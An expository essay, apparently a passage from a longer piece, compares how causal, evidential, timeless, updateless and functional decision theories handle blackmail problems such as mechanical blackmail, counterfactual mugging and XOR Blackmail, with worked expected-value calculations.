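The best evidence that a TDT agent refuses to pay comes from Parfit's hitchhiker, a different problem that *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* lists among those that TDT wins and both CDT and EDT lose. In this case, from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man is stranded in the desert, and a driver who is good at reading faces will take him home only if she expects him to reward her afterwards. In Yudkowsky's figures, the rescue costs her $20 and the reward is $100. A man who would treat the rescue as settled once he was home would keep his $100, and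 the driver can see this, so she leaves him in the desert. To get home, he must treat the rescue as depending on what he would do afterwards. A victim who reasons the same way about the letter refuses to pay.

Yudkowsky also says that an agent following any reflectively consistent theory would leave the $1,000 even if she could see the million already in box B. He calls a theory reflectively consistent if its followers would not wish that they decided in some other way.

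Paying whenever the letter arrives would also fail a test that Yudkowsky uses against CDT. Suppose one time in ten the predictor waits and fills box B only after seeing what the agent takes. A CDT agent who doesn't know whether the predictor has moved yet takes only box B, because a 10% chance of causing a $1,000,000 gain is worth more than $1,000. If a friend tells him the predictor has already moved, he takes both boxes and gets only $1,000. He would therefore pay his friend not to tell him, which Yudkowsky considers a terrible sign in a decision theory. A victim who pays whenever she reads the letter has a similar problem. Before the blackmailer made the prediction, the victim should have been willing to pay up to $1,000 to have her mail burned unread, provided the blackmailer would foresee it.

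However, Yudkowsky's guarantee does not cover blackmail. He imagines an agent called Gloria, who works out what happens to agents who make each possible decision and then makes the one with the best result. No one does systematically better than Gloria on what he calls decision-determined problems, where the outcome depends on what an agent decides and not on how she decides it. He intends TDT agents to choose as she does on these problems. But by his definition, the outcome can depend only on decisions that the agent definitely faces at some point. A victim who would refuse never gets the letter, so she never faces the decision that the blackmailer is predicting. Similarly, in Parfit's hitchhiker, a man who wouldn't pay never gets home, so he never faces the choice to pay. But Yudkowsky's own reason for excluding that case is that how easily someone blushes may depend on how he reasons as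 well as on what he will do.

TDT also has no general rule against giving in to threats. Yudkowsky imagines a superintelligence that will wipe out the agent's species unless she rewrites herself to choose whichever option comes first in the alphabet. He would think badly of a decision procedure that did not comply. In his description, the threat does not depend on a prediction that she will give in. Being someone who refuses would therefore not have prevented it, so she should comply.

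These claims make refusal the better reading of TDT in mechanical blackmail, but this is an inference from the hitchhiker case, and TDT's formula does not settle it. Refusal also depends on how the blackmailer makes her prediction. If she uses the victim's age and bank balance, her forecast is like the gene in the chewing-gum case. It may be good evidence of whether the victim will pay, but it doesn't depend on the output of the victim's reasoning, so a TDT agent pays. If she works through the victim's likely reasoning, her forecast is more like the choice made by Andy's copy, although she isn't running the same computation. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* describes TDT as incomplete for cases like this, in which one computation reasons about another without simulating it exactly.

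### Would a TDT agent want to stay one?

By Yudkowsky's own standard, a decision theory fails if its followers would rather follow another. Readers of his 2009 post *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* soon looked for cases where TDT would fail this way. One commenter imagined submitting a program to play a single prisoner's dilemma in a pool of programs that follow TDT. The TDT programs have seen the submitted program's code, but in any given game they assign equal probability to playing against it and playing against another TDT program. Each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other player gets nothing.

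Suppose the submitted program follows CDT and therefore defects. A TDT program that cooperates gets 5 half the time and nothing the other half, averaging 2.5. If it defected, any TDT opponent would defect too, and it would get 1. So the TDT programs cooperate, and the CDT program gets 6. A TDT program submitted in its place would get 5. The commenter concluded that a TDT agent should submit the CDT program, or rewrite itself to defect if it had to play in person.

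Yudkowsky replied that he had designed TDT for problems in which others respond simply to what the agent does, whereas these programs respond to how the agent's choice depends on theirs. He also wondered whether the TDT programs might defect against any CDT program to discourage people from submitting one, and he called the question of who "acts first" in such a contest an open problem. The blackmailer in the running example responds only to whether the victim would pay. A blackmailer who also considered how the victim would respond to the blackmailer's strategy would raise the harder problem.

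Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong contributor, objected that TDT agents would want to become more like updateless agents, which choose whole policies, for the same reason that CDT agents would want to become TDT agents. How far blackmail supports this objection depends on how the TDT agent treats the letter. If she treats its arrival as fixed, she will pay, though the day before it arrived she would have rewritten herself to refuse. If she recalculates whether it would have been sent given her choice, blackmail gives her no reason to change.

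But recalculating helps only with observations that depend on her own output, and the result of a coin toss does not. She may therefore still want to change before a problem like counterfactual mugging, where an agent who would pay if the coin landed one way is rewarded only if it lands the other. Yudkowsky says in his post that Nesov and Dai may have solved one of TDT's open problems with their updateless theory. Nesov considered the general idea of an updateless theory rather empty, because it achieved reflective consistency more or less by definition and explained little about how to choose the policy.

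## How does updateless decision theory arrive at refusal?

A TDT agent has to decide whether to treat the letter as fixed. An updateless decision theory (UDT) agent doesn't have to decide this, because she chooses using the beliefs she had before she observed anything. Counterfactual mugging shows what this adds to TDT, because the agent in that problem observes a coin toss that her choice cannot affect.

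### Counterfactual mugging

The problem comes from Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, a predictor known to be honest, tells the agent that it tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks her for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if it had predicted that she would pay the $100 on tails. She had never heard of the arrangement, so she could not have committed to paying in advance, and she will never meet Omega again.

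Under CDT she keeps her money, because the coin has already landed and paying would cost her $100 and bring her nothing. EDT gives the same answer, because once she knows that the coin landed tails, learning that she had paid would only be bad news. Before the toss, however, someone who would pay on tails could expect 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, while someone who would refuse could expect nothing. Nesov asks whether giving up $100 for a benefit that exists only in a counterfactual counts as winning.

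LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* describes TDT's answer as apparently undefined. A UDT agent pays Omega. Her output affects both the tails case, where she hands over the money, and the heads case, where Omega consults its prediction. She gives each case its probability before the toss, one half.

In a symmetrical variant, Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if the agent would have paid had it landed the other way. An agent who always pays gains $9,900 either way. An agent who considers only the side that came up refuses, because her $100 has no effect on the $10,000, and so she gets nothing either way. This variant makes a stronger case for updatelessness than Nesov's original, in which an agent who pays on tails loses $100 and gets nothing in return.

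UDT's recommendation depends heavily on the agent's prior beliefs. One reader of Nesov's post invented "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. Suppose that before meeting either, the agent thinks she will meet No-mega with probability *p* and Omega otherwise. A policy of paying Omega is then worth (1 − *p*) × $4,950, and refusing is worth *p* × $10,000, so paying is better only if *p* is below about one third. A UDT agent can't ignore No-mega just because Omega turned up, so if her prior is poor, she may keep making poor decisions after seeing evidence against it.

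### Choosing the output of a program

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has access to its own source code, *S*, and receives an input, *X*, which contains all its memories and sensory data. It must return an output, *Y*. Dai then asks what would follow if *S*, given *X*, returned *Y* instead of something else.

He starts with the consequences for other programs. If a program runs *S* on *X*, it will receive *Y* at that step, and one can trace the effects through the rest of its run. The choice also affects a program that never runs *S* but contains another procedure that gives the same answers, either always or only on certain inputs. A predictor with a good model of the agent is such a procedure.

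Dai then treats the physical world as a very large program that runs *S* somewhere inside it. The agent doesn't know which program describes her world, so she has a list of candidates, *P₁*, *P₂* and so on, and preferences about how they run. For each output she could return, she estimates how the programs would run, and returns the output with the highest expected utility. Her estimates come from what Dai calls a "mathematical intuition". He assumes she has one but doesn't explain how it would work, which is still a serious gap in the theory.

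Dai illustrates the method by writing counterfactual mugging as a program, with heads and tails swapped from Nesov's version. The agent starts with $100. If she would pay, and Omega predicts perfectly, she ends up with nothing if the coin lands one way and $10,100 if it lands the other, an average of $5,050. If she would refuse, she keeps her $100 either way. Paying is therefore better by $4,950 on average, the same figure as Nesov's. Omega doesn't have to predict very well. With these amounts, she should pay if doing so makes the $10,000 reward more than one percentage point more likely.

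An ordinary Bayesian agent first uses *X* to rule out every world in which she wouldn't have received it, then rescales the probabilities of the remaining worlds to add up to 1. Dai's agent skips this step. Often this makes no difference. If nobody in a given world runs *S* on *X* or predicts the result, that world turns out the same whatever *S* returns on *X*, so it adds the same amount to the value of every output and cannot affect which is best. Skipping the step matters when, in some world, the agent does not observe *X* but someone acts on what she would have done if she had. Examples are the world in counterfactual mugging where Omega's coin lands the other way and the world in mechanical blackmail where no letter comes.

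An updateless agent can still learn, despite the name, as an example from Dai shows. An urn contains five red and five white balls, and someone draws them one at a time. Before each draw the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red, and she is scored on accuracy. Her best policy is to state the proportion of red balls among those left, which is 1/2 at first and 4/9 after one red ball. A Bayesian who updated after each draw would state the same numbers. Dai's agent arrives at 4/9 because her output for "one red ball so far" affects her score only in the runs that start with a red ball.

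### Choosing the whole policy

In this first version of the theory, which Dai now calls UDT1, an agent given input *X* chooses the best output for *X* without also choosing her outputs for other inputs. Dai had assumed that outputs chosen this way would together make up the best policy. His second post gave an apparent counterexample, in which two copies of an agent receive different inputs and have to return different outputs.

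The same difficulty arises with a single agent. Suppose she sees how a coin landed and then asks for either $10 or $20. She gets the money only if she would have asked for the same amount had the coin landed the other way. If she expects she would ask for $10 on tails, she does best to ask for $10 on heads, and the same reasoning leads her to ask for $10 on tails. She would have to change both requests together to get $20.

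Dai's correction, UDT1.1, has the agent choose her outputs for all inputs at once. McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states it formally. For each policy *f*, the agent calculates

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

She finds the policy *f\** for which this sum is greatest. When she receives the input *X*, she returns *f\**(*X*).

A policy *f* assigns an output to every input she might receive. *E* is a list, (*E₁*, *E₂*, …), that describes one complete run of each program she cares about, and the sum is over all such lists. *M*(*f*, *E*) is the probability, according to her mathematical intuition, that the programs would run as *E* describes if her algorithm implemented *f*. For each *f*, these probabilities add up to 1. *U*(*E*) is the utility she assigns to the programs running that way.

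The input *X* comes in only at the last step, so, as McAllister points out, the agent can do all her calculating before any input arrives and look up the answer afterwards. In UDT1, *M* depends on the particular input and output instead of on a whole policy, so she has to calculate afresh for each input. In the coin example, the UDT1.1 agent compares four policies and asks for $20, because asking for $20 on both sides gets her $20, asking for $10 on both sides gets her $10, and the two mixed policies get her nothing.

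A reader had already proposed a similar idea in a comment under Dai's 2009 post: *S* should return the output its creator would have listed for *X*, given enough time to write a table of the best output for every input. The programmer in Counterfactual Blackmail, who follows CDT but would build an agent that refuses to pay, is in effect filling in one row of such a table.

Soares and Fallenstein argue for choosing policies on the general ground that "Do whatever is best given what I have observed" is itself a policy. An agent who selects policies can adopt it whenever it is the best one, while an agent who always conditions on her observations cannot always do what the best policy requires. The argument is sound if we measure performance by the agent's prior beliefs. But a victim who already has the letter may ask why she should still care about that measure, and much of the later criticism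 of these theories starts from this question.

### Solving mechanical blackmail

Mechanical blackmail can also be written as a short program of the kind Dai uses:

```
if S("letter") is "pay":
    start the countdown and send the letter
    if S("letter") is "pay":   the agent loses $1,000
    otherwise:                 the agent loses $1,000,000
otherwise:
    the agent loses nothing
```

The first line is the blackmailer's prediction, and the third is the agent's own decision. With a perfect predictor, both come from the same function with the same input, so they always match. The fourth line, where the agent loses $1,000,000, therefore never runs.

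The agent has two policies to compare. Suppose her policy is to pay if she gets a letter. The blackmailer predicts this and starts the countdown, the letter arrives, and the agent pays. In the formula, *M* gives this history a probability of 1, so the policy has an expected utility of −$1,000. Now suppose her policy is to refuse. The blackmailer predicts this too and does nothing, so no letter arrives and the expected utility is $0. The agent adopts the policy of refusing because its expected utility is higher.

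She doesn't need to know how likely she is to attract such a blackmailer. If the chance is one in a thousand, paying has an expected cost of $1 instead of $1,000, and refusing still costs nothing. With a perfect predictor, the size of the demand doesn't matter either, and she would refuse even a demand for one dollar. Both the probability and the size of the demand matter once the blackmailer can make mistakes.

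Carl, the CDT agent, starts reading at the third line. He knows from the letter that the first line came out as "pay", so he discards the branch in which nothing happens and compares only the two losses. The updateless agent already refuses without the contract that Carl wanted to sign the day before, so she would pay nothing for it and has no reason to have her mail burned unread.

UDT chooses between whole policies, and it counts more than what each policy would cause. Soares and Fallenstein show why the second part is necessary with an updateless version of CDT, which compares whole policies only by what they would cause. An agent who follows it refuses to pay in Counterfactual Blackmail but still pays in Retro Blackmail, because no policy she adopts now can have caused her original source code to be different.

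Under UDT, the agent asks what follows from her algorithm having a certain output, whether or not the output causes it. One way to work this out is to search for proofs, which Soares and Fallenstein demonstrate on a simpler form of Retro Blackmail where the agent has no chance to modify herself. They rank the possible outcomes from best to worst: losing nothing, losing $100 million and losing $150 million. The procedure starts with the best outcome and looks for a proof, in a standard formal system for arithmetic, that paying leads to it. There is none, because an agent who pays gets blackmailed. The procedure then looks for a proof that refusing leads to the same outcome, and finds one. The researcher's copy runs the same algorithm, so if the algorithm's output is to refuse, the copy also refuses and the researcher doesn't release the virus. The procedure therefore returns "refuse" without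 considering the two worse outcomes, regardless of how long ago the researcher obtained the code.

### With the letter in her hand

Suppose the updateless agent finds herself holding the letter. Soares and Fallenstein describe the corresponding moment in Counterfactual Blackmail, when the agent sees that the virus is out. She reasons that the best policy is to refuse on seeing this, so she should refuse. They concede that it may look strange for an agent not to condition on what she observes. In a sense, they write, she acts as if she couldn't tell whether she was really seeing the virus or was only part of the blackmailer's prediction.

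The words "as if" matter because UDT doesn't require the agent to doubt that she is a real person with a real letter. Her algorithm has one output for the input "letter", which determines both what the blackmailer predicts and what she does if a letter comes. She therefore can't choose "refuse" for the prediction and "pay" for the letter in her hand.

If the blackmailer is a perfect predictor, an agent who would refuse never receives the letter. An agent who has the letter and is about to refuse should therefore suspect that the problem is described wrongly. Perhaps the blackmailer has made a mistake, or she sends letters to everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless describe what their FDT agent, Fiona, would think if the letter came. She would reason that if she pays, she loses $1,000, and if she refuses, she is never blackmailed, so she refuses. They add that her reasoning is correct,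 since she never does get blackmailed.

That defence works only for perfect predictors. If the blackmailer has made a mistake, Fiona's refusal costs her $1,000,000 in the actual world. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this. On their view she should take the act that does best in her hypotheticals, even if it leaves her badly off given what she has observed. She is then in much the same position as the agent who pays Omega on tails, since both accept a real loss because of what their policy would have earned them if things had gone differently. The two problems are less alike when the blackmailer is a perfect predictor, because someone could refuse him to avoid ever getting a letter and still think it foolish to pay Omega.

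Fiona wouldn't want to switch to CDT, pay the blackmailer and then switch back. If FDT allowed this, a blackmailer who understood the theory could foresee the switch, and Fiona would be as tempting a target as Carl.

### The equation for functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares write the rules for CDT and FDT in the same form, which makes them easy to compare:

CDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

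FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

*P* is the agent's probability distribution, *G* is her graph of what depends on what, and *x* is what she has observed. *V* is the utility of the outcome, and E(V | …) is its expected value under the conditions after the bar. "Argmaxₐ" means she takes the act *a* that makes this value greatest. *G* needs to show only causes and effects for CDT, but for FDT it also has to show how facts about the world depend on the outputs of functions. Nobody has a general method for drawing such a graph.

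FDT appears on both sides of the second equation. On the left it stands for the act the agent chooses. On the right it is a variable in her model that stands for whatever her decision function returns when it receives *P*, *G* and *x*. Yudkowsky and Soares underline the symbols inside this variable to distinguish the two uses. The equation isn't circular, because she doesn't need to know the variable's value to ask what would happen if it were "pay" or "refuse". They cite a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene that shows how a program can contain an accurate description of itself.

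The two rules set different nodes, and they also use the observation *x* differently. CDT's rule conditions on *x*, so the agent considers only scenarios in which she has made that observation. In FDT's rule, *x* determines which node she sets.

Fiona's graph for mechanical blackmail has one node for her function's output when she receives the letter and another for its output when she receives no letter. The blackmailer's prediction determines which node controls her action. She sets the first node if the letter comes and the second if it doesn't. If she sets the first node to "pay", the blackmailer predicts payment and sends the letter, so that node controls her action and she loses $1,000. If she sets it to "refuse", the blackmailer predicts refusal and sends nothing, so the second node controls her action and she loses nothing.

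TDT's formula could be read either as holding the letter fixed or as recalculating whether it came. FDT's equation recalculates it, though Yudkowsky and Soares don't apply the equation quite consistently in print. In a version of Newcomb's problem where the agent can see that box B is full, they add her observation to the formula as a condition but leave it out of the figures that follow, which fit the general equation. If Fiona did treat the letter as a condition in mechanical blackmail, she would compare the same two losses that Carl does.

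### Where acts and policies come apart

Under the FDT equation, the agent chooses one output at a time, as in UDT1. In mechanical blackmail this gives the same result as choosing a policy. The agent has nothing to decide without a letter, so her output for "letter" is her whole policy.

A small change to the case makes the two methods differ. Suppose publication would hurt only the agent, so the blackmailer risks nothing by making a threat. Her letter is equally likely to arrive by post or by email, and she cannot control which. She predicts how the agent would respond to each and starts the countdown if the agent would pay in response to at least one.

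| The agent's policy | Average result |
|---|---|
| Pay whichever way the letter comes | −$1,000 |
| Pay in one case and refuse in the other | −$500,500 |
| Refuse whichever way the letter comes | $0 |

The agent might receive the letter by post and believe that she would have paid if it had come by email. She considers changing only her output for the posted letter. If she outputs "refuse", the blackmailer still starts the countdown because of the email case, and she loses $500,500 on average. If she outputs "pay", she loses $1,000, so she pays. If the letter comes by email instead, she can reason the same way about the post, so each decision to pay justifies the other.

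An agent who started out believing that she would refuse an emailed letter would also refuse a posted one, and would lose nothing. So when the agent chooses one output at a time, her decision depends on what she already expects of herself, and UDT1 does not determine which expectation she should start with. Under UDT1.1, or the version of FDT that chooses policies, she compares all the rows of the table at once and refuses in both cases.

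## Which demands does an updateless agent refuse, and which does it pay?

An updateless agent refuses every demand from a blackmailer who predicts perfectly, because such a blackmailer never threatens someone who would refuse. Ordinary blackmailers sometimes misjudge people, and some don't try to judge them at all. An agent that refuses them will sometimes suffer the threatened damage, so it has to compare that risk with what it would lose by paying.

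### The refusal condition

Let rP be the probability that the agent receives a threat if her policy is to pay, and rR the probability that she receives one if her policy is to refuse. Suppose that the damage always follows a refusal, as it does in mechanical blackmail. Paying then costs her rP × *c* on average, and refusing costs her rR × *D*. Refusing is the better policy when

rR × D < rP × c

This is the same as rR / rP < c / D. If refusing would spare her nine threats out of ten, rR / rP is one tenth, and she should refuse any demand larger than a tenth of the damage. The overall frequency of blackmail still makes no difference, because it changes both rates by the same factor.

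Carl, the follower of CDT, pays when the chance *q* that the damage would follow a refusal is greater than *c* / *D*. The updateless agent can allow for the same doubt by using *q* × *D* in place of *D*, and she then pays when

q × (rR / rP) > c / D

The two tests differ only by the factor rR / rP, which equals 1 when the blackmailer ignores the agent's policy. When he prefers to target victims who would pay, the factor is less than 1, and the updateless agent refuses some demands that Carl would pay.

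Of the demands Carl pays, she refuses the larger ones. Suppose the damage is $1,000,000 and refusing would cut the number of threats she receives by 99%. She pays a demand for $9,000 and refuses one for $11,000, while Carl pays both. A blackmailer who knows this can ask her for just under $10,000. Her policy therefore limits what an imperfect blackmailer can take from her, but it doesn't always stop him.

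The two rates, rR and rP, have to measure how the chance of a threat depends on her policy, which population statistics may not do. If a blackmailer picks his victims by their bank balance, and rich people are also more likely to pay, a survey will find that payers receive more threats than refusers. But a policy of refusing wouldn't prevent any threats, so rR equals rP.

### How good a judge must the blackmailer be?

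Yudkowsky and Soares consider a version of mechanical blackmail in which the blackmailer makes mistakes. She threatens everyone who would pay, but has a 0.09% chance of wrongly predicting that a refuser will pay. Fiona, their FDT agent, reasons that if she pays, she will always be threatened and lose $1,000. If she refuses, she will be threatened 0.09% of the time and lose 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average, so she refuses.

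If 10,000 people in her position would all pay, they lose $10 million between them. If they would all refuse, nine lose $1,000,000 each and the rest lose nothing, for a total of $9 million. Each of the nine has received the letter and knows that the blackmailer has misjudged her, but on Yudkowsky and Soares's view she should still refuse.

The two policies cost the same when the error rate is 0.1%, since 0.001 × $1,000,000 = $1,000. Above that rate, Fiona pays. Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.011% as a rate at which she would pay, but this must be a mistake, because refusing would then cost her only $110 on average. They may have meant 0.11%, at which refusing would cost her $1,100 on average.

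Even at 0.09%, refusing is only slightly better for Fiona than paying. She should pay if the blackmailer overlooks more than a tenth of the people who would pay, because paying would then cost her less than $900 on average. She should also pay if losing $1,000,000 would be more than about 1,111 times as bad for her as losing $1,000, which could easily be true if the larger loss would bankrupt her.

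Refusing is still the better policy at much higher error rates in Counterfactual Blackmail, where the researcher demands $100 million and threatens damage of $150 million, so *c* / *D* is two thirds. If the researcher always releases the virus against agents that would pay, an updateless agent should refuse unless he would also release it against more than two thirds of those that would refuse. This limit falls as the damage increases, and would be 10% for damage of $1 billion.

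Newcomb's problem works with an even less accurate predictor. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) considers one who is right only 75% of the time, and describes one way he could work. He tosses a coin. If it lands tails, he simulates the agent and acts on what the simulation does. If it lands heads, he fills box B or leaves it empty at random. A blackmailer who worked this way would threaten 75% of the people who would pay and 25% of those who would refuse. The first row of the table gives the paper's figures, and the other two are calculated by applying the same coin toss to the blackmail cases.

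| Problem | Best policy against a perfect predictor | The other policy |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Take only box B: $750,000 | Take both boxes: $251,000 |
| Mechanical blackmail | Refuse: −$250,000 | Pay: −$750 |
| Counterfactual Blackmail | Refuse: −$37.5 million | Pay: −$75 million |

Someone who takes only box B gives up $1,000 for a chance of $1,000,000, so even a poor predictor makes it worthwhile. Someone who refuses in mechanical blackmail risks $1,000,000 to save $1,000. If the predictor is equally good at recognising both kinds of people, he must be right more than 50.05% of the time to justify one-boxing, more than 60% to justify refusing in Counterfactual Blackmail, and more than 99.9% to justify refusing in mechanical blackmail. Mechanical blackmail is close to the worst case for refusing once the blackmailer can make mistakes, because so little money would prevent so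 much harm.

### Blackmailers who threaten everyone

An indiscriminate blackmailer sends the same letter to every address on a list. Refusing doesn't make the letter less likely to come, so rR equals rP and the refusal condition reduces to *D* < *c*. The updateless agent therefore pays whenever the demand is smaller than the damage. If she doubts that the blackmailer will do the damage, she compares the demand with *q* × *D* instead. Carl does the same in both cases.

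Often she won't know which kind of blackmailer has written to her. If a fraction *m* of blackmailers are indiscriminate, the rest are perfectly selective, and all send identical letters, someone who would pay hears from all of them, while someone who would refuse hears only from the indiscriminate ones. So rR / rP is *m*, and she should refuse when *m* is less than *c* / *D*. If the demand is $500 and the damage is $2,000, she should refuse if fewer than a quarter of blackmailers are indiscriminate. With the sums in mechanical blackmail, she should pay if more than one in 1,000 blackmailers is indiscriminate.

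A few indiscriminate blackmailers can make paying the best policy, which lets selective blackmailers collect as well. If the two kinds wrote different letters, the agent could pay the indiscriminate ones and refuse the selective ones, so a selective blackmailer has good reason to make his letter look like a mass mailing.

The same calculation applies to a single blackmailer whose type she doesn't know. Suppose that before any letter arrives, she thinks there is a 1% chance that he threatens everyone and a 99% chance that he is perfectly selective. With the sums in mechanical blackmail, refusing would cost her $10,000 on average and paying would cost her $1,000, so she pays. Refusing is better only if her prior probability that he threatens everyone is below 0.1%.

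Suppose it is 0.05%, so she refuses. If a letter comes, she can be certain that the blackmailer is indiscriminate, because a perfectly selective one would not have written to her. Carl would say that she now knows enough to justify paying. But she keeps to the policy she chose using her prior, under which refusing costs $500 and paying costs $1,000.

An updateless agent can still respond to evidence about the blackmailer from sources other than the letter. Suppose the local news always reports an indiscriminate blackmailer's letters before she receives hers, and never reports a selective blackmailer's. Her policy can then treat a letter that follows a news report differently from one that doesn't. She gets both a report and a letter 0.05% of the time whatever her policy is, so she should pay in that case. A letter without a report comes only from a selective blackmailer, and only to someone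 who would pay in response, so she should refuse. This assumes that a selective blackmailer can't plant a news story.

Threats to many people at once are more complicated, because the victims may all reason alike. Yudkowsky and Soares give an example in which voting costs each of ten agents $1,000, and each receives $1,000,000 if all ten vote. Agents who follow CDT, and know that the others do too, stay at home unless they start out convinced that the other nine will vote. Agents who follow FDT vote, because they realise that the others are reasoning as they are.

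Yudkowsky and Soares don't apply this argument to blackmail, but it can be extended to an indiscriminate blackmailer who writes to a whole town only if he expects enough people to pay. One person's refusal might make no difference to him. If a thousand residents refuse for the same reasons, their common policy could stop the mailing, and each of them should treat that outcome as depending on her own decision. How far the argument applies depends on how alike their reasoning is, and Soares and Levinstein admit that there is no full theory of when two decision procedures are similar enough.

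### What the blackmailer has to lose

A blackmailer is unlikely to threaten everyone if carrying out the threat would hurt her too. In mechanical blackmail, for example, a blackmailer who cares only about her average result has to be more than 99.9% sure of payment before she makes the threat. The arithmetic behind that figure follows, along with the same calculation for other demands.

Let *s* be her probability that the victim will pay, and *L* what she loses if the victim refuses. Starting the program is worth *s* × *c* − (1 − *s*) × *L* to her, which is positive when

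s > L / (L + c)

If *L* is $1,000,000 and *c* is $1,000, a blackmailer who is 99.5% sure that the victim will pay expects to gain $995 from payment and lose $5,000 from refusal, for a net loss of about $4,000. A victim who seems perfectly timid but has a 1 in 200 chance of losing her temper and refusing is therefore a bad target.

If the blackmailer raised her demand to $100,000, she would need to be only 91% sure of payment. But *c* / *D* would rise to a tenth, so an updateless victim would refuse unless the blackmailer's error rate was above 10%. In Counterfactual Blackmail, a researcher who cared only about his average payoff would release the virus if he was more than 60% sure of payment. Soares and Fallenstein's risk-averse researcher would want to be surer.

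A blackmailer's profit also depends on how many people would refuse. If the blackmailer with a 0.09% error rate examines 20,000 people, half of whom would pay, she threatens the 10,000 payers and, by mistake, nine refusers. She collects $10 million and loses $9 million. If only a tenth would pay, she collects $2 million from 2,000 payers but also threatens about 16 refusers and loses about $16 million. At this error rate, she makes money only if more than about 47% of people would pay. Below that level, she does better to give up blackmail, which also protects the remaining payers.

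Refusing to pay does not protect anyone from a blackmailer who loses nothing by carrying out his threat. When *L* is zero, any chance of payment makes a threat worthwhile, and he has no reason to choose his victims carefully unless sending letters is expensive. These calculations also treat the blackmailer's habits as fixed, so they don't cover a blackmailer who adopts a habit in order to defeat refusal.

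### XOR Blackmail

In XOR Blackmail, the sender of a letter asks for money without threatening any harm. An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy predictor, well known for honesty, finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how she would respond to a letter from him. In the letter, he asks for $1,000 and states that he has sent it if and only if either she has no termites and will pay, or she has termites and will not pay. ("XOR" stands for "exclusive or", which means that exactly one of two things is true.) The agent receives the letter and must decide whether to pay.

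Yudkowsky, writing as EY in *termite dilemma*, objects to calling this case blackmail because the predictor didn't put the termites there. Nothing the predictor does will affect the infestation.

There are four possible worlds, because the letter may or may not come and the termites may or may not be there. If the predictor is perfect, each policy rules out two of them.

| Her policy | She has termites | She has no termites |
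|---|---|---|
| Pay if the letter comes | No letter; she loses $1,000,000 | Letter; she loses $1,000 |
| Refuse if the letter comes | Letter; she loses $1,000,000 | No letter; she loses nothing |

The letter is good news for someone who would pay, because they get it only if their house has no termites, and bad news for someone who would refuse. But termites are equally likely under both policies. If their probability is *t*, paying costs *t* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *t*) × $1,000 on average, and refusing costs *t* × $1,000,000, which is less for any *t* below 1. With a 10% chance of termites, a payer loses $100,900 on average and a refuser loses $100,000.

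In the refusal condition, *D* is the damage that follows from refusing. The termites do the same damage to people who pay, so *D* is zero here, and she should refuse even if the predictor is often wrong. Setting *D* to $1,000,000 would wrongly favor paying. With a 10% chance of termites, the letter reaches 90% of payers and 10% of refusers, so rR × *D* would be $100,000 and rP × *c* would be $900.

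XOR Blackmail is a household version of a case that Soares and Fallenstein call Evidential Blackmail. A rich artificial agent has invested in a company and thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who can predict the agent perfectly finds out whether there is a scandal, then uses the termite letter's rule to decide whether to send a message asking for $100 million. An agent that would pay loses $100 million 99.6% of the time and $150 million the rest of the time, an average of $100.2 million. An agent that would refuse loses $600,000 on average. EDT recommends paying, even though an agent that would pay loses 167 times as much on average.

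### Three ways to read the letter

Eve, the EDT agent in Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, has the termite letter and knows that it is true. If she pays, she can infer that she has no termites and will lose only $1,000. If she refuses, she can infer that she has termites and will lose $1,000,000. Paying is much better news, so she pays. Yudkowsky points out that her payment makes the predictor's statement true. Anyone who can predict her actions and learn before she does whether a misfortune has happened can take money from her whenever none has.

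Carl refuses. In his causal graph the infestation comes before his choice, so paying would not change its probability and would only cost him $1,000. Because he knows he will refuse, he can infer from the letter that he has termites. He also believes that if he had paid, the letter would still have come, the termites would still have been there, and he would have been $1,000 poorer. As in mechanical blackmail, he is imagining a case in which a perfect predictor makes a mistake.

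Fiona also refuses, but she reasons that if she had paid, the predictor would have foreseen it, and she would have had termites and no letter. Her graph has an arrow from the output of her decision function to the prediction but none to the termites. Paying could therefore change only the circumstances in which the letter comes, and Soares and Levinstein observe that this is no real improvement for her.

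Soares and Levinstein's account of her reasoning isn't quite consistent with this. In it, she says that if there were termites and she paid, she would lose $1,001,000, which is Carl's figure. But if her paying means that no letter comes to a house with termites, she never sends the $1,000 in that case and loses only $1,000,000. Soares gives the correct figure in an exchange with an anonymous commenter, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The conclusion is the same with either figure.

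The commenter in that exchange agrees that the best strategy at the outset is never to pay, but he is tempted to pay once he knows he will receive a letter. He reasons that if the predictor is perfect and he pays, he must be in a world without termites, so it looks as though paying can rid his house of them. Soares replies that paying has no effect on termites and wastes $1,000. The agent controls whether the letter comes when the house has termites or when it doesn't. She should ask whether it is worth $1,000 to make the letter come only when the house has no termites.

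Soares adds that refusing can help even though a refuser never actually proves the predictor wrong. In Soares's words, "forcing the contradiction never works, but it always would've worked". To make his prediction, the predictor has to imagine her reading the letter in a house without termites. If she would refuse there, she would make the letter false, so an honest predictor can't send it to her in that situation.

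In mechanical blackmail, by contrast, Carl and Eve pay because refusing there causes the loss of $1,000,000, and only Fiona refuses. Together, the two cases distinguish FDT from both CDT and EDT.

### Can the evidential theorist avoid paying?

The usual defences of EDT don't help much here. Eells's tickle defence works in the chewing-gum case because the agent can feel the craving that the gene gives her. In XOR Blackmail, the link between paying and termites comes from the predictor's rule for sending the letter. Eve can know her own mind perfectly and still infer from the letter that refusing would mean termites. Yudkowsky and Soares say that she also pays if she reconsiders her choice after becoming confident that she will pay. She refuses only if she gives paying a probability of exactly zero, because then she can't work out what paying would be evidence of. They agree with the philosopher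 James Joyce that a theory that needs this kind of help can't claim to be the correct account of rational choice.

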